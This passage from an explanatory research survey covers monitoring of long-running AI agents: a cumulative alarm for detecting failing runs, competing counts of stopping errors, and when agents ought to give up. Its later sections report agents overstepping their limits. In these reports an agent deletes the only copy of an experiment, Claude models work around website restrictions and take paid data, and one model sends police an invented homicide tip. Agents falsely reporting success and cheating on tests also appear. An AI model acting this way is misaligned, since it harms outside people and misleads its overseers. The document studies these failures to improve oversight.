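They compared the rule with their own reading of 15 long runs, and it agreed on 12. It wrongly flagged useful work that is repetitive by nature, such as formatting table cells one at a time. It also missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to the next, because no sequence of actions recurred.

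Both errors occur because an action's similarity to an earlier one doesn't show whether the task has progressed. An agent that clicks, types and presses Enter twenty times could be filling in twenty cells or repeatedly failing to fill in one. A detector has to check what changed, and Kumar and colleagues suggest tracking milestones or changes to files.

Strong agents also don't typically fail by looping. Repetition was among the best predictors of failure for the small UI-TARS model, but it ranked much lower for the stronger system, which more often finished quickly and reported success.

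### An alarm that combines several signs

The main proposal in *CURA* is a monitor that adds up several weak signs of trouble. At each step, it calculates a score S from such things as how much the agent writes, how often it uses phrases like "not working", and whether the screen changes in ways that are unusual for successful runs. It keeps a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main setting. If every step scored 1.5, W would rise by 1 per step and the alarm would go off at step 17. Normal steps lower the total. Wald's sequential test also keeps a running total, but W cannot fall below zero, so a long good start does not delay the alarm if the run later goes wrong.

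The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, to keep false alarms below 10%. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before they ended, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. On runs not used to set the threshold, it caught 41%. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% at a similar false alarm rate, so a well-chosen step limit provides much of the same benefit.

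Stopping the run whenever the alarm sounded was a bad policy. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs, it saved 27% of the steps but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The false alarms ended 29 of the 290 runs that would have succeeded, which accounts for the eight-point drop across 361 tasks. Stopping failing runs early could not offset this loss because it did not solve any more tasks.

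The alarm was more useful as a signal to bring in a stronger model. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. The stronger model stepped in during 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Some of these would have succeeded anyway, since the researchers attributed about 13 changed results to ordinary variation between runs.

The monitor caught none of the failures on document and media-player tasks. Those runs tended to end quickly and look normal until the agent confidently made a false claim, so only a check of the finished work could have caught them.

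### How common stopping errors are

Two studies that classify agents' mistakes give very different figures for stopping errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs from benchmarks in software engineering, command-line work and biology. People marked where each run first went wrong, and the researchers also checked and standardised existing labels for every step of the software and command-line runs. An AI judge then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and command-line runs into types. Of these, 189 (2.7%) were termination errors, such as declaring success too early, giving up too soon or failing to stop.

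The earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in teams of agents working on benchmark tasks. Human experts developed the taxonomy from about 150 runs, and a language model labelled a larger collection. Two of the types, ending prematurely and not recognising the conditions for ending, concern stopping. Together they make up about 18% of the failures recorded, nearly seven times the share Rahman and colleagues found.

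Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. MAST records whether a type of failure occurs in a run, while Rahman and colleagues count every mistaken step. Suppose an agent enters 15 invalid commands, makes four planning errors and then stops too early. Stopping too early is one of 20 mistakes (5%) but one of three types of failure (33%). Counting every step gives stopping a smaller share because a run can contain dozens of bad commands but usually ends only once. The 189 termination errors could have affected up to about 17% of the roughly 1,100 runs in which annotators located a first mistake.

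The categories also differ. Rahman and colleagues put a repeated action under "action", a run that hits its step limit under "tool and environment", and a failure to test the result under "verification". In any of these cases, the run may have ended at the wrong time. MAST has a separate type for repeated steps, which makes up about another sixth of its failures. Counting loops as stopping errors would bring MAST's total to roughly a third, but would add much less to the newer study's total if repeated actions were only part of its "action" group.

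A third reason is that Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. An agent that misread the task at step 5 and submits its work at step 40 has made one mistake, at step 5, because submitting was reasonable given what it believed. About 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step labelled correct. Kumar and colleagues, who judged claims by the outcome, would count many such endings as false finishes.

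The systems also differ. Agents in a team have to recognise when their conversation is over, which a single agent with a submit command does not have to do. The labels are uncertain too. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on a mistake's broad group (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly on its exact type (0.30). The newer paper also has unfilled placeholders in its text, so its figures may change.

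To estimate the chance that an agent will stop at the wrong time, a developer needs the share of runs that ended too early or too late. Neither percentage is that share, but *CURA* measured something closer to it.

### When an agent should give up

Whether an agent should stop after a mistake depends on how well it can recover. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where a failing test often exposes the error, and 19% in command-line work. A rule that stopped at the first mistake would therefore prevent success in most of the affected software runs but relatively few of the command-line runs.

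Several mistakes in a row are a stronger warning. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in command-line work. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error leading to the next. Hard tasks would also produce clusters of errors, even if no error caused another. A monitor could use the pattern in either case, but it would have to find the mistakes while the agent is still running, which is difficult. Even when given the whole log, none of six leading AI judges located the first mistake in more than a third of the software or command-line runs.

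An agent that keeps working can also do damage that its success score doesn't reflect. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all, and judged every one unnecessary for the task and three-quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources so it could continue.

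Agents have behaved similarly outside the closed environments of benchmarks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some models got data that a site offered only for a fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The report does not compare these cases with all the runs in which Claude stopped properly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents do this.

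Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a task with no obvious point at which to give up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model sent an invented tip through a police form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The model should have skipped the page. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, so an agent also needs a general instruction to abandon a task that would affect people outside it.

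The agent also needs a way to act on that instruction. In a separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, but in some cases attempted to stop. An attempt to stop is useful only if the program running the agent recognises it and ends the run. In the experiments on faulty tests described earlier, adding a tool for reporting a defect reduced cheating. A similar tool would let an agent report a restriction instead of working around it. *CURA*'s unused failure command shows that providing the tool is not always enough. After the incidents on real websites, Anthropic relied on a limit outside the model, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.
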